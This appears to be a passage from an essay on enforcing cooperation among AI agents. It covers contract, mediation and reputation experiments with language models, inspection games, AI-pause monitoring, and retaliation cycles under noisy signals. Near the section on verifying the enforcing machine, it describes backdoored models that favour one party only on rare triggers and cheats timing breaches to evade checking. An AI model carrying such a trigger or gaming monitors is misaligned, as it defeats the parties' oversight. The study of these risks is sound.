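Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires a high enough chance of another round. The experiment set that chance at 0.8, well above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs in their prisoner's dilemma.

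However, the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to reject any contract and defect. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests that the gaps are explained by "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. A contract changes the payoffs openly, and a mediator reduces the problem to whether to delegate. Reputation requires a player to interpret a stranger's history and guess how that stranger will interpret its own. The models seemed to do this poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history at all, and the fuller histories made results worse.

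The quality of the proposals also mattered. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Because the agents voted on proposals, one good proposal was often enough for everyone. Mediation did slightly worse, largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best move but still randomized to "stay unpredictable".

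The advantage of contracts over repetition also depended heavily on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the closest match to the reservoir, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84. In the three-player public goods game, they scored 0.33, 0.47 and 0.88. So two operators who expect to meet again may gain little from an executor, while a larger group may gain a lot from a contract. Mediation would be expected to score lower in the larger game if a single holdout can undo the arrangement for everyone.

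The experimenters simulated populations in which better-scoring models became more common, to see what happens when users switch to the models that earn most. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became nearly universal. Repetition did as well as the other two even though it has no executor. Much of its earlier shortfall therefore came from models that handled the games badly, and stronger models may need less help than these did.

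Contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". They also note that the contract designs that rule out inefficient equilibria can distribute welfare unequally, so the guarantee in *Get It in Writing* applies only to total welfare.

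The ranking applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms. Tewolde warns that the voting stage may explain some of the success of contracts and mediation, and that reputation might have done better if the agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

A different mechanism, mediation, held up best in a messier setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 produce and barter three perishable goods for 200 rounds. An agent could accept a trade and then not deliver its own goods. They compared eight conditions, including contracts with a fixed penalty of 6 for a breach, twice the value of one traded unit. They also added increasing numbers of agents that existed only to disrupt the market. When they refined the disruptive agents' prompts over six versions, the most effective attack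 cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3% but did not collapse the market.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

In *CoopEval*, payments were automatic. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when the terms require interpretation. Its test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Stepping on a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all red for one player and all blue for the other. Players score 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing if they fail to reach it.

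A player can promise to pay for some of its partner's future moves, then refuse to pay when the partner reaches the relevant square. The prompt told six models to be selfish, and each played a copy of itself on 80 boards. They broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

Before some games, the players could negotiate a contract. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments, both players confirmed it, and software then made the payments. In another, the negotiation stayed in natural language and the judge reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the next move. On boards where each side needed the other, the results were:

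| Arrangement | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract compiled to code | 79% |
| Contract in natural language | 46% |

Surprisingly, an enforced contract did worse than no contract. The judge's mistakes don't seem to explain this, since Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, though that figure wouldn't include moves it wrongly refused. Both kinds of contract also covered about 2.6 squares per game. The players needed four between them, so they still had to make further deals.

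With natural-language contracts, the models proposed 1.4 extra arrangements per game, against 3.0 with compiled contracts, and accepted half as many. They cited the contract as their reason for turning down a trade 94% of the time, compared with 74% with compiled contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement and overlooked what it left out. The explicit list of squares in the compiled contracts may also have made gaps easier to notice.

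Compiled contracts helped most when one side was unreliable. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B on the same type of board, it scored 0 on average without a contract and 54 with a compiled one. On boards where only one player needed help, these contracts raised the weaker player's earnings by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's.

Under a third kind of contract, players shared points instead of paying for squares, much like the transfer at the reservoir. On the boards with one stronger player, only one side gave points in 39% of these agreements. Transfers are simple to write, but they make it easy for the party with more bargaining power to take most of the gain.

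The study is limited by its small or fairly old models and its short, two-player games. Apart from some extra pairings, each model played only against itself. Most models played each board once per contract type. When the experimenters ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, its completion rate under natural-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points, though the ranking of the contract types stayed the same.

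### Terms that leave something out

Nothing unexpected happened in CT-Bench, so a contract that listed squares could cover everything that mattered. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do worse where the parties can't foresee every outcome. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a contract can be incomplete. It may allow several courses of action without specifying which to take, or it may require something that turns out to be impossible.

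In one test, language models negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The models did well when little could go wrong. In one highly uncertain environment, only three of nine pairings agreed on a contract that benefited both sides, and the models rarely added clauses for contingencies unless prompted to. Nothing enforced the contracts, and the models broke them in 16% to 90% of episodes against a cooperative partner. Instructions or incentives to keep the contracts cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less.

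An unforeseen event, such as a drought at the reservoir, can defeat a contract. Suppose overdrawing alone now earns 10, but the contract still sets the transfer at 2.5. A breacher keeps 7.5, more than the 3 it would earn by complying. If the operators had foreseen the drought, they could have written a formula that raised the transfer to at least 7. They might even have dropped the quota for that season. Together they earn 6 if both keep to it and 10 if just one overdraws, so one could draw extra and pay the other 4, leaving them with 6 and 4. Software that applies the old terms can't produce this arrangement.

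A judge could take the drought into account, but it might also misread an ordinary season. Suppose it misses 10% of breaches and wrongly charges a compliant operator 10% of the time. Overdrawing then raises an operator's chance of paying from 10% to 90%, so the transfer t must satisfy 0.8t ≥ 2, which raises the minimum from 2 to 2.5. If both error rates were 30%, the minimum would be 5. The wrongful payments cancel out on average between two honest operators, but each now has a reason to persuade the judge that the other cheated.

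Neither approach removes the problem entirely. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that, when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents reach in equilibrium and the best they could achieve together. The gap can be closed if the agents also care about the group's welfare. A sensible compromise is to let code handle the events the parties foresaw and send the rest to a judge, with some way to reverse a bad decision.

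### Time to object

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, propose that an agreement name arbitrators in advance, set standards of evidence and allow a period for cancelling high-value commitments. They also propose a clearance period, which would delay a transaction so that the people responsible could stop it before it took effect. The agreement should also specify whose reading of the terms is final, since otherwise each side can insist that its own agent acted correctly.

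In one example, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realizes it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent closes the deal above the new limit because it checked its authority only at the start. The company can't cancel on its own, because the seller may already be shipping goods. A cooling-off period would have given someone time to catch the mistake.

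Reid and colleagues concede that these remedies work only at human speed. A controller that reads the reservoir's meters every hour takes 336 more readings during a two-week dispute and may act on each one. A longer window gives people more time to find an error, but it delays compensation and leaves later decisions dependent on a disputed decision.

The delay causes less trouble for a contract than for a mediator. An executor can hold a disputed payment and return it if the accusation proves false, but if a mediator responds to an apparent breach by overdrawing, the water can't be put back. The parties could let the executor freeze deposits immediately but require it to wait for a person's decision before changing how much anyone pumps. They would then have to decide in advance how much each party may draw while the dispute is open.

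## Detecting a breach in time to respond

Deposits, mediators and grim triggers help only if someone detects a breach and reports it before the reservoir runs dry.

### How much detection is enough

Let g be what a lone breacher gains, and L what it loses if the response comes in time. If that happens with probability q, the breacher expects to lose qL, so complying is at least as good as breaching when

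qL ≥ g, or q ≥ g/L.

At the reservoir, g is 2, so a deposit of 2.5 deters breaches only if the executor detects at least 80% of them in time. The threshold falls to 40% with a deposit of 5 and to 20% with a deposit of 10. Under grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.9, a detected breacher loses 18 in present value, so detecting one breach in nine is enough. This threshold is the same whether the operator plans to overdraw once or every season until its neighbour notices.

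Heavy penalties can make up for poor sensors, but only if the sensors raise few false alarms. Deterrence depends on how much more likely an agent is to be penalized after a breach than after complying, as it does when a judge makes mistakes.

Once a breach begins, the parties have a limited time before a response comes too late. Detection uses up part of that time, and the rest is the response window. Suppose random spot checks would uncover a continuing breach m times a month on average. The chance of at least one finding within w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). With a deposit of 5, this chance has to reach 40%, so mw must be at least 0.51. The monitoring needed is therefore inversely proportional to the time available. If a finding is still useful three months after the breach begins, the checks have to produce one about every six months on average. If it is useful for only one month, they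 have to produce one about every two months.

### When the inspector is a player too

An inspection game models one party checking whether another is meeting an obligation that it might prefer to break. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) aim for a scheme that ideally induces compliance, and they assume that any violation would be strategic. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold as above for the simplest case. The inspector also has its own interests in the game, which can undermine deterrence.

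Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Checks waste money if every passenger pays, but without them nobody has a reason to pay. In equilibrium, the inspector checks at random and some passengers travel without a ticket. The chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.5 per check, the inspector checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% dodge the fare. The fines then exactly cover the cost of checking. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors.

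An inspector that decides case by case will skip checks that look wasteful, so some cheating continues. It can do better by committing to a policy in advance. *Inspector Leadership* (1996) studies games in which the inspector credibly announces its strategy beforehand, and Avenhaus shows that this can produce full compliance even when false alarms hurt both sides. A program that runs its checks whether or not they seem worthwhile could make such an announcement credible. The program wouldn't also have to carry out the punishment.

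In Avenhaus's model, the inspector chooses how sensitive to make the alarm. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer breaches but raises more false alarms, so the best choice is the least sensitive alarm that still deters. Suppose the reservoir meter's errors follow a bell curve and overdrawing raises the average reading by two standard deviations. An alarm set one standard deviation above the honest average catches 84% of breaches and wrongly flags honest operators 16% of the time. If the executor sets it at 2.2 standard deviations, it catches 42% of breaches and wrongly flags honest operators 1.4% of the time. With a deposit of 5, an alarm deters if these two rates differ by at least 40 percentage points, so both settings deter. An engineer who aimed for the most accurate detector could therefore choose the first setting and wrongly flag about eleven times as many honest operators as deterrence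 requires.

The timing of inspections also affects deterrence. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) introduces a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, trace the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The agency's critical times range from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium, because some materials take much longer than others to turn into weapon parts.

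Avenhaus and Krieger solve a small case with two periods and one inspection. Suppose an inspector can visit the reservoir once in two months and has to detect a breach within the month it begins. If the inspector always came in the first month, a cheat would wait for the second. If there are no false alarms, the inspector should choose each month with equal probability. The chance of a timely visit is then one half, so the deposit has to be at least 4. If a timely visit also misses one breach in five, the deposit has to be at least 5.

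An inspection deters violations better if the other side can't tell whether it has already happened. Avenhaus compares the two situations in a year-long game in which a violation pays more the longer it lasts. One inspection takes place during the year, and another at the end detects any violation with certainty. If the first inspection also makes no mistakes, the penalty needed to deter a violation is at least half of what a full year's violation would earn when the violator can see the inspection happen, but only about 37% when they can't. An enforcement program that publishes its code should therefore reveal how often it inspects but draw the dates from an unpredictable random source.

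### An agreement that becomes harder to monitor

Somebody has to pay for these inspections. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when two rivals would choose to do so. In the model, two countries consider a 36-month pause in developing more capable AI. One is the leader, and the other, the follower, is six months behind. The game runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
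2. If it accepts, each country pays 27m in advance.
3. Each then pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one advances, monitoring produces a true, public finding at an average rate of m per month.
5. If a finding arrives in time, the other country either restarts its own program or keeps waiting.

Before monitoring costs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances alone gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, while the country that waits gets 0.6. As at the reservoir, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat to restart is credible because once one country races, the other gets more by racing too (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

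A secret advance gains 0.7 over cooperation if nobody responds in time. A timely response lowers the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2, so the deterrence condition requires a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. To reach a 32% chance of detection in that time, monitoring has to produce 0.0319 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring can therefore make cheating unprofitable even when the average wait for a finding is much longer than the 12 months available.

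The burden of monitoring must also be smaller than the benefit of cooperation. Cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings per month. At that rate, monitoring takes 6.89 months to reach the 32% chance of detection needed for deterrence. If a secret advance would succeed sooner, deterrence would require more monitoring than the agreement is worth to either side, and the agreement can't hold.

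Monitoring that deters a secret advance wouldn't necessarily stop one. At the minimum level of monitoring, an advance would succeed 68% of the time. Even at the highest level either country would pay for under this agreement, an advance begun on the first day would succeed about half the time. A government that wanted a high chance of stopping a determined cheat would need far more monitoring than that.

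The follower is only six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading to it. That source dries up as the gap closes. During the pause, however, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore runs faster, even though neither side has broken the agreement and the gap in capability hasn't changed. Gan calculates how this affects the agreement:

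| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings per month needed | Each side's payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement can't sustain itself. At month 24, deterrence is still technically possible, but maintaining it would leave each country with 0.699, less than the 1.0 it gets by racing. A fixed detection standard also eventually fails because the response window shrinks. Detecting an advance after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

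The reservoir would have the same problem if both operators kept to the quota but installed more pumps every season. An agreement that limited pumping capacity as well as water use would keep the time available to respond from shrinking.

The end date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a secret advance could succeed, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need 13.79 months at the start and have only 12, so the agreement never begins. With a one-month delay between a finding and the restart, the agreement ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. With a two-month delay, it ends in month 10.9. An automatic response could avoid this delay, but it would leave no time to check whether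 the finding was true.

More evenly matched rivals have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, they could at least begin one. The parties can also make cooperation more valuable by committing the follower to match the leader's safety research. If monitoring verifies this, the agreement in Gan's example lasts until month 25.5.

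These dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and writes that there is no evidence to guide the model's values for survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to catch a secret advance by the leader. If that period shrinks too, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

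Two other assumptions affect the result. The model treats a follower that overtakes the paused leader as having gained a decisive advantage, although in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The payoffs also assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, while the scenario that supplies the other inputs puts it at 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore better supported than any particular end date, and a more dangerous race doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to enforce.

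### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, but an inspection can also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm, and another might attack it or build up its own forces in response. The first state can allow inspections, which make secret arming easier to detect but may also help the other state in a war.

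A deal requires inspections that reveal enough to make secret arming unprofitable, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, no deal is possible. The model implies that without this conflict, a deal could always be made, even if one side could arm quickly and decisively, and that monitoring would never have to be perfect. Fear of cheating isn't enough to explain why such deals are rare, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

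In Coe and Vaynman's starkest case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow the regime. The inspections therefore never reassured outsiders, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which states could count through espionage.

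The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the problem important, but it doesn't show how often the problem was decisive, since these cases also involved other disagreements.

One reply is to limit something that outsiders can measure without entering sensitive places. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place at a few large facilities, but weapons work could be hidden at many military bases, so verifying a ban on it would require much more intrusive inspections. At the reservoir, measuring the water level reveals less about an operator's business than installing a meter on every machine, although it may not identify who overdrew.

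Operators could also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each operator's meter could record hourly readings in a sealed form that nobody can alter, and the operator could then prove that they add up to no more than the quota. The neighbour wouldn't learn when the operator's factory was running. But the proof covers only metered water, so it wouldn't detect water drawn from a hidden well. Weekly proofs would reveal a breach sooner than a single proof at the end of the season, but they would also show roughly how water use changed from week to week.

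A third reply is to limit what the inspecting side can do with the information. The conditional disclosure devices described earlier reveal private facts only to a counterpart whose own device already prevents it from exploiting them. They would solve Coe and Vaynman's problem in principle, but the inspecting state's device would have to control its army, which is much harder to arrange than control of a pump.

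### Verifying the enforcing machine

When a program enforces the agreement, the parties also have to verify the program. If it follows a short fixed rule, they can read the rule and use trusted hardware, as described earlier, to confirm that it is running. If the program is a neural network, they can take a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it processes an input. A matching fingerprint shows that the running model is the one they examined, but not how it will behave. No single weight among the billions corresponds to a rule such as "penalize anyone who exceeds the quota".

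The parties can test the model instead, but tests cover only some of the situations it might face. If it makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a controller that makes a decision every hour, or 8,760 a year, could still make almost nine mistakes a year. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A dishonest builder could train the model to favour one operator only when a rare combination of readings appears, which random tests would probably miss.

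The same weights can also behave differently depending on the model's instructions, tools and memory, so the parties would have to verify the whole system and recheck it after every change. It is safer to let the model interpret evidence but leave the penalty to a short program with fixed limits, so that a mistake by the model can do only so much damage.

### Agents that pay to check a teammate

An experiment by Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, shows how much memory can matter. Four agents must escape a room by entering a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to check another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody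 volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps what is left only if it escapes.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a fixed schedule and ran the experiment with six models. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. These are the average numbers of checks per game:

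| Model | No memory | Reliable teammate | After one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when the teammate was always right. The two smaller models changed much less. An inspector who tested Claude Opus 4.6 without memory would have overestimated how much it checked after a run of reliable games by a factor of almost four.

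The models also reacted differently to failures. After a teammate made one mistake, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at that teammate from 7% to 48%. Claude Opus and Sonnet instead spread their checks across the team, including agents that had made no mistakes. If these models were enforcing an agreement, one operator's breach could lead to more inspections for every operator.

More checking didn't make the agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and earned the least, while GPT-5.1 earned the most in every scenario. In scenarios where the teammate sometimes failed, Gemini's agents survived only 44% of the time, against 84% for GPT-5.1's, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered. But Chen's rules made waiting dangerous, so this doesn't show that enforcers in general should check less. The experiment also used simple arithmetic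 puzzles and was small, with five runs per model with a reliable teammate and ten for each schedule of failures.

The teammate's errors followed a script, but a real cheat could choose when to breach, and could behave well until the others stopped checking. With a reliable teammate, Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed none of its few remaining checks at that teammate. A cheat could also space out its breaches. Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures spread further apart, even though the latest failure was more recent in the second case. Against a partner that can exploit such habits, an enforcer has to keep making random checks often enough to deter breaches, however good the partner's record looks.

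## How one false alarm becomes a cycle of retaliation

Every extra check also increases the chance that a faulty gauge will report a breach that never happened. The damage then depends on how the accused operator responds to a penalty it didn't deserve. If both operators use tit for tat, which copies the other side's last move, a single mistake can keep them in conflict indefinitely, even though each overdraw is answered with exactly one overdraw.

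### Two mistakes at the reservoir

Suppose each operator sees the other's draw correctly. In season 2 the first operator overdraws by accident because its valve sticks. In season 6 the same thing happens to the second operator.

| Season | First operator | Second operator | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps to quota | Keeps to quota | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Overdraws by mistake | Keeps to quota | 5, 0 |
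| 3 | Keeps to quota | Overdraws | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Overdraws | Keeps to quota | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Keeps to quota | Overdraws | 0, 5 |
| 6 | Overdraws | Overdraws by mistake | 1, 1 |
| 7 and after | Overdraws | Overdraws | 1, 1 |

From season 3 on, each operator is punishing the other for the previous punishment. They average 2.5 a season while they alternate, and 1 after the second mistake. If the mistake in season 6 had instead been the first operator's valve jamming shut just as its program was about to overdraw, both would have kept to the quota from that season on. So only another mistake can break the cycle, and the next one is as likely to worsen the conflict as to end it.

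### The long run with rare errors

Now let each operator's move come out wrong with a small probability ε every season, independently of the other's. Next season's odds depend only on what both did this season, which makes this a Markov chain, a process whose future depends on its present state and not on how it got there. It has four states:

| This season ↓ / next season → | Both keep | Only first overdraws | Only second overdraws | Both overdraw |
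|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| Only first overdraws | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| Only second overdraws | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| Both overdraw | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each column adds up to (1 − ε)² + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε² = 1, so if every state has probability 1/4 this season, each has probability 1/4 next season too. Because the chain can move from any state to any other, this is the only distribution that stays the same from season to season, and the chain approaches it from any start. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its seasons in each state. Each operator therefore keeps to the quota half the time and earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per season. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the same average for two tit-for-tat players who make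 errors.

The long-run result does not depend on ε because errors both start and end retaliation, and making them rarer slows both equally. But ε does affect how quickly cooperation declines. The chance that an operator keeps to the quota n seasons after a fully cooperative one is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ, so with a 1% error rate it takes about 34 seasons to fall to 75%. An operator with a discount factor of 0.9 gives little weight to seasons that far off, so its weighted average is still about 2.91.

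The loss occurs because both operators retaliate. By Imhof and colleagues' formulas, an operator that never retaliates earns about 3 − 4ε per season against tit for tat, or 2.96 with 1% errors, well above the 2.25 it would earn by playing tit for tat itself. But giving up retaliation is also risky. In their model of a population that contains only tit for tat, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, the defectors eventually take over.

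In experiments with people, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar also found that accidental errors reduced cooperation when the partner followed strict tit for tat (*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*). Their example of such an error is an e-mail that goes unanswered because the network is down.

### Who knows that it was a mistake

The stuck valve was an error of execution, because the first operator did take too much water, as its own meter shows. An error of perception occurs when an operator keeps to the quota but the other side's gauge shows an overdraw. Tit for tat responds the same way to both, so the Markov chain also describes two operators whose pumps always work but whose gauges misread with probability ε. The two errors differ in what the operators know, which affects who can stop the cycle.

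An operator that breaches an agreement through an error of execution knows why a penalty is coming and can accept it without retaliating, which is called contrition. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, show that two contrite players return to cooperation soon after a mistaken breach. But if one player wrongly believes that the other breached, they fall into the same run of retaliation as tit-for-tat players. The accused player has done nothing to be contrite about, so it sees the penalty as an unprovoked attack.

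Suppose the second operator's gauge reads high in season 2, when both kept to the quota. The two operators would then describe the following seasons quite differently:

| Season | What happened | According to the first operator | According to the second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both kept to the quota | Both complied | The first breached |
| 3 | Second overdrew | The second breached without cause | We penalized the first |
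| 4 | First overdrew | We penalized the second | The first breached again |
| 5 | Second overdrew | The second breached again | We penalized the first |

By season 5, each agent has counted two breaches by the other and none of its own. Neither is lying, and both logs are accurate except for one reading, so each operator can cite its log as evidence that the other side started the cycle.

### One gauge or two

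The logs differ because each operator relies on its own gauge. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) distinguishes public monitoring, in which everyone sees the same imperfect signals, from private monitoring, in which each player sees only its own. If both operators read one shared gauge and it gives a false reading, the penalized operator may dispute the reading, but it knows why it was penalized. Both can also work out from the agreed rule when the penalty should end.

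False alarms still wipe out much of the gain from cooperation when they are public. Aoyagi and colleagues consider grim trigger with a 10% chance of error in each player's signal and a discount factor of 0.9. In each round, there is a 19% chance that at least one signal is wrong and cooperation ends for good. The players keep only about 37% of what cooperation adds over mutual breach. At the reservoir, that would be an average payoff of about 1.74 instead of 3.

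Private signals add a different difficulty. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, illustrate it with two traders who exchange fruit by post. Each can send good fruit or save money by sending bad, and good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. They trade twice, and either can punish bad fruit by refusing the second trade, which leaves both worse off. If both traders can see what arrived at each end, the threat deters cheating, and the losses shrink toward zero as spoilage becomes rarer.

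Now suppose each trader sees only the fruit it receives. If a trader is sure that its partner sent good fruit but receives bad fruit, it has to conclude that the fruit spoiled. Its partner almost certainly received good fruit and expects to go on trading, so refusing to trade would only lose a profitable deal. The trader therefore ignores the bad fruit. But if both traders would ignore bad fruit, neither has a reason to send good fruit. Bhaskar and van Damme show that some cooperation survives only if each trader cheats part of the time, so that bad fruit is evidence of cheating. The resulting loss can be substantial even when spoilage is very rare.

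In this example, a telephone doesn't solve the problem, even though a complaint would make a private signal public. The recipient believes that the fruit merely spoiled, and prefers to say nothing because a complaint would set off a punishment that also hurts the recipient. Bhaskar and van Damme extend this result to any fixed number of trades, but they also cite proofs that communication can restore cooperation when the game has no fixed end. The reservoir contract instead encourages complaints, because a successful one earns a payment.

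Two gauges that nearly always agree cause less trouble if the rule uses only recent readings. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show that players can always coordinate what they do next if their behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent signals. Under grim trigger, one old discrepancy between two logs can matter forever. With a short memory, it eventually stops affecting either player's decisions. A short memory doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, as tit for tat depends only on the previous season and still produces cycles of retaliation.

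People cope with private signals better than the theory suggests. Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. Some saw their partner's moves exactly, while others saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. In the last four games of each session, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with exact information, 58% with public signals and 46% with private ones. With noisy signals, the most common cooperative strategies did not retaliate after a single bad signal. The long-run figure of 2.25 is therefore a prediction about programs that follow tit for tat exactly, which people with unreliable information mostly didn't do.

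Cooperation is harder to sustain in groups. Aoyagi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which players changed partners every round and couldn't see what happened in other pairs. If everyone stops cooperating after meeting one defector, a single defection spreads from pair to pair until nobody cooperates. In these experiments, cooperation survived only in very small groups.

### Two readings of the same conflict

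*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two ways in which misjudging an opponent can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility. Each relies on threats to protect itself, and the other takes the threats as proof of bad intentions. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because it saw their offers of compromise as weakness. Jervis associates the first model with the First World War and the second with the Second, but warns that neither war fits its model exactly.

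MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of lecture notes based on Jervis's work, sums up the spiral model's prescription as conciliation and the deterrence model's as unyielding firmness. Each policy makes matters worse when used in the other's situation, because punishing a frightened state makes it more belligerent and conceding to an aggressor invites further demands.

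Suppose the second operator at the reservoir imposes a penalty and the first then overdraws. The first operator might be playing tit for tat and consider itself wronged, or it might be an exploiter that overdraws whenever it can. If the second operator thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of facing an exploiter, it should still think so afterwards, because both types would have overdrawn. Further rounds of punishment and overdrawing would not change that estimate. Only restraint by the second operator would distinguish the two types, because a retaliator would return it and an exploiter would not. But if the first operator is an exploiter, the second will earn 0 instead of 1 for a season by showing restraint, and the exploiter may learn that it gains by overdrawing. For this reason Jervis regards the quarrel between the two models as more a dispute about the other side's intentions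 than one between rival theories.
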